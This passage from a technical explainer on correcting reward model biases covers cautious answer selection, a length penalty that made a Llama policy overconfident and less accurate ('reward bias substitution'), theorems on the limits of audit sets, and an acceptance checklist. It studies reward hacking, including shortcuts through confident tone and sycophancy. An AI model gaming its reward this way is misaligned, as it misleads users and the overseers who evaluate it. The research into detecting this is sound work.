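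Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on GSM8K questions and also used it on two harder question sets. The table shows the accuracy of the answers chosen from N = 512 candidates, with the highest accuracy at any N up to 512 in brackets.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward and prediction error | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
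| Prediction error alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the caution penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 points. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. The penalty can therefore protect a team from a bad score without improving the score itself. If choosing by familiarity alone works as well as choosing by the combined score, the quality direction may not be adding anything.

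Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt in their examples asked for the final answer in a set format, and Yu and colleagues say that the penalty favours answers that follow it. In the laundry problem from the third section, the penalty moved the wrong answer from 1st place to 996th out of 1,000. Accuracy on MATH-500 was also surprisingly low, at most 13.6%. Guo and colleagues got 54.6% from a similar Llama model on problems from the same source, so many answers here may have failed for reasons other than the mathematics.

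A larger predictor reproduced the hidden states more accurately but selected worse answers, probably because it also reproduced unfamiliar hidden states well. Replacing the reward model's hidden state with the output of a random network removed most of the benefit. At N = 512, the best version with a random network reached 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 81.0% for the best version with the reward model's features.

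Yu and colleagues also prove that, in the linear model from the third section, the relative gap between cautious selection and the best possible choice shrinks to zero as N grows. The proof assumes an idealised predictor.

Caution can penalise an unusually good answer because it is unusual. Yu and colleagues used it only for selection, so there is also no evidence that it works during training. A policy trained on the cautious score could learn to write text that has a low prediction error and still contains a shortcut.

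### A length penalty that led to overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues tested a simple length penalty in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a Skywork reward model as the scorer. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each value. The table compares the runs with no penalty (λ = 0) to the runs with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

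| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

TriviaQA consists of general knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words. With the penalty, the model became more confident but less accurate on TriviaQA, and its confidence became a less reliable sign of whether its answers were right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a team that checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the harm, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

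Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A reward model may give higher scores for several superficial features at once, such as length and a confident tone. If a team penalises one of them, the policy can still raise its score with the others. Here the two are also linked, because caveats add words. Dropping caveats both reduces the length penalty and earns a higher score from a reward model biased towards confident answers.

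This can happen even if the correction leaves the weight on confidence unchanged, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that length L, confident tone C and quality Q are normally distributed among the original policy's answers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Longer answers tend to be less confident (correlation −0.5) and slightly better (correlation 0.3), while C and Q are uncorrelated. The score is L + C + Q, but readers care only about Q.

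With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimised policy's average for each feature rises by the covariance of that feature with the score, divided by β. For β = 1 this gives:

| Average after optimisation | Score L + C + Q | Corrected score C + Q |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.5 + 0.3 + 1 = 0.8 | −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 |
| Confident tone | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quality | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 1.0 |

Removing length from the score makes the answers shorter, as intended. But the reward for length had also been limiting confidence, since this policy's long answers contain more caveats. Confidence doubles when that reward is removed. Quality falls because the policy loses some of its better answers, which tended to be long.

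The experiment fits this account but does not prove it. Shorter answers may have lowered TriviaQA accuracy in another way, such as by leaving less room for reasoning. A run that penalised both length and unjustified confidence would help distinguish between the explanations. The result also comes from one small policy and one reward model, though each setting was run four times, so it is unlikely to be an accident of a single run.

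Other features may also be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but in the training experiment their measure of sycophancy did not change significantly.

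### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one optimised on the old score and one on the corrected score. They check whether true quality rose and whether the use of any other shortcut changed. In a clean success, quality rises and use of the other shortcuts stays the same. In a contaminated success, quality rises but use of another shortcut also changes. In a substitution, quality stays the same or falls while use of another shortcut changes. In an overcorrection, quality falls although use of the other shortcuts has not changed.

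Their first theorem is that an audit set alone cannot distinguish these outcomes. They construct four original policies and keep everything else the same, including the audit set, the score, the correction and the strength of the KL penalty. Each policy leads to a different one of the four outcomes, but any statistic a team could compute from the audit set is identical in all four cases, even if the team knows the true quality of every answer in it.

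The example with L, C and Q shows how this can happen. The correction again removes L from the score, and the audit set is the same each time because its answers come from other sources. Only the correlations among the original policy's answers differ.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
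| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Clean success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that audit sets usually mislead. It assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, that scores and features are bounded on the policy's answers, and that no feature duplicates another. It also assumes that the audit set stays the same while the policy changes. A team whose audit set consists of its own policy's answers is in a better position, because it could measure the correlations in the table.

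If that team looks only at rankings, it will still miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score changes no ranking, but it has the same effect on training as halving β. In the worked model from the third section, halving β erased the whole gain from optimisation. Corrections often change the spread of the scores, so a team can mistake the effect of a change in optimisation strength for an effect of the correction itself.

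The second theorem shows that a team can always identify the outcome if it also has answers from the policies optimised on the old and corrected scores, can measure the true quality of those answers, and tracks every other shortcut. Besides the earlier assumptions, this requires that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. That is roughly true of length and confidence but not of a count such as the number of headings, because a very short answer has no room for many headings.

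The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these measurements. In practice, no team knows true quality exactly or has a complete list of shortcuts, so a good result means only that the correction did not increase any shortcut on the list. The classification also uses averages, so it can miss a change that makes some answers much more confident and others much less.

Few published corrections have this evidence. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, counting the reviewers' own retests. Another 12 measured an improvement in an optimised policy but did not track a full set of other shortcuts. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of an optimised policy.

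### An acceptance checklist

This checklist combines the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues with the tests from earlier sections.

1. Before testing, write down the shortcut to correct, the other shortcuts to track and the measure of quality. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Headings, stock phrases and any habit found during monitoring belong on the list too.
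2. Score edited answers to fresh questions with the old and corrected scores. The targeted edit should raise the corrected score by less than before, and no other edit should raise it by more. Include pairs in which the longer or more cautious answer is better, and check that it still wins.
3. Rescale the corrected score so that its standard deviation among answers to the same question matches that of the old score.
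4. Optimise both scores from the same original policy, using the N or the KL penalty planned for the real system. A short training run will do, repeated with several random seeds.
5. Have graders compare the two sets of optimised answers without knowing which is which. Then have them compare the answers from the corrected score with the original policy's, because a correction can improve on a bad score and still be worse than no optimisation.
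6. Measure every shortcut on the list in both sets of answers. For confidence, check whether it still goes with correctness as well as how high it is. Look at the extremes as well as the averages.
7. Repeat the test with a policy from a different model family. If the results differ, accept the correction only for the policy on which it worked.

The team can then decide as follows.

| Quality of the optimised answers | Other shortcuts | Decision |
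|---|---|---|
| Better | No clear change | Accept the correction for this policy and this amount of optimisation |
| Better | At least one has increased | Use it only with close monitoring, and test a correction for the new shortcut |
| Same or worse | At least one has changed | Reject it, and try correcting the linked shortcuts together |
| Worse | No clear change | Try a weaker correction |
| Same | No clear change | Keep the old score and look for another cause |

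If a weaker correction also lowers quality, the feature probably carries information about answer quality, and the team should refit on pairs that separate its useful and useless forms. The team should test each revised correction on new questions.
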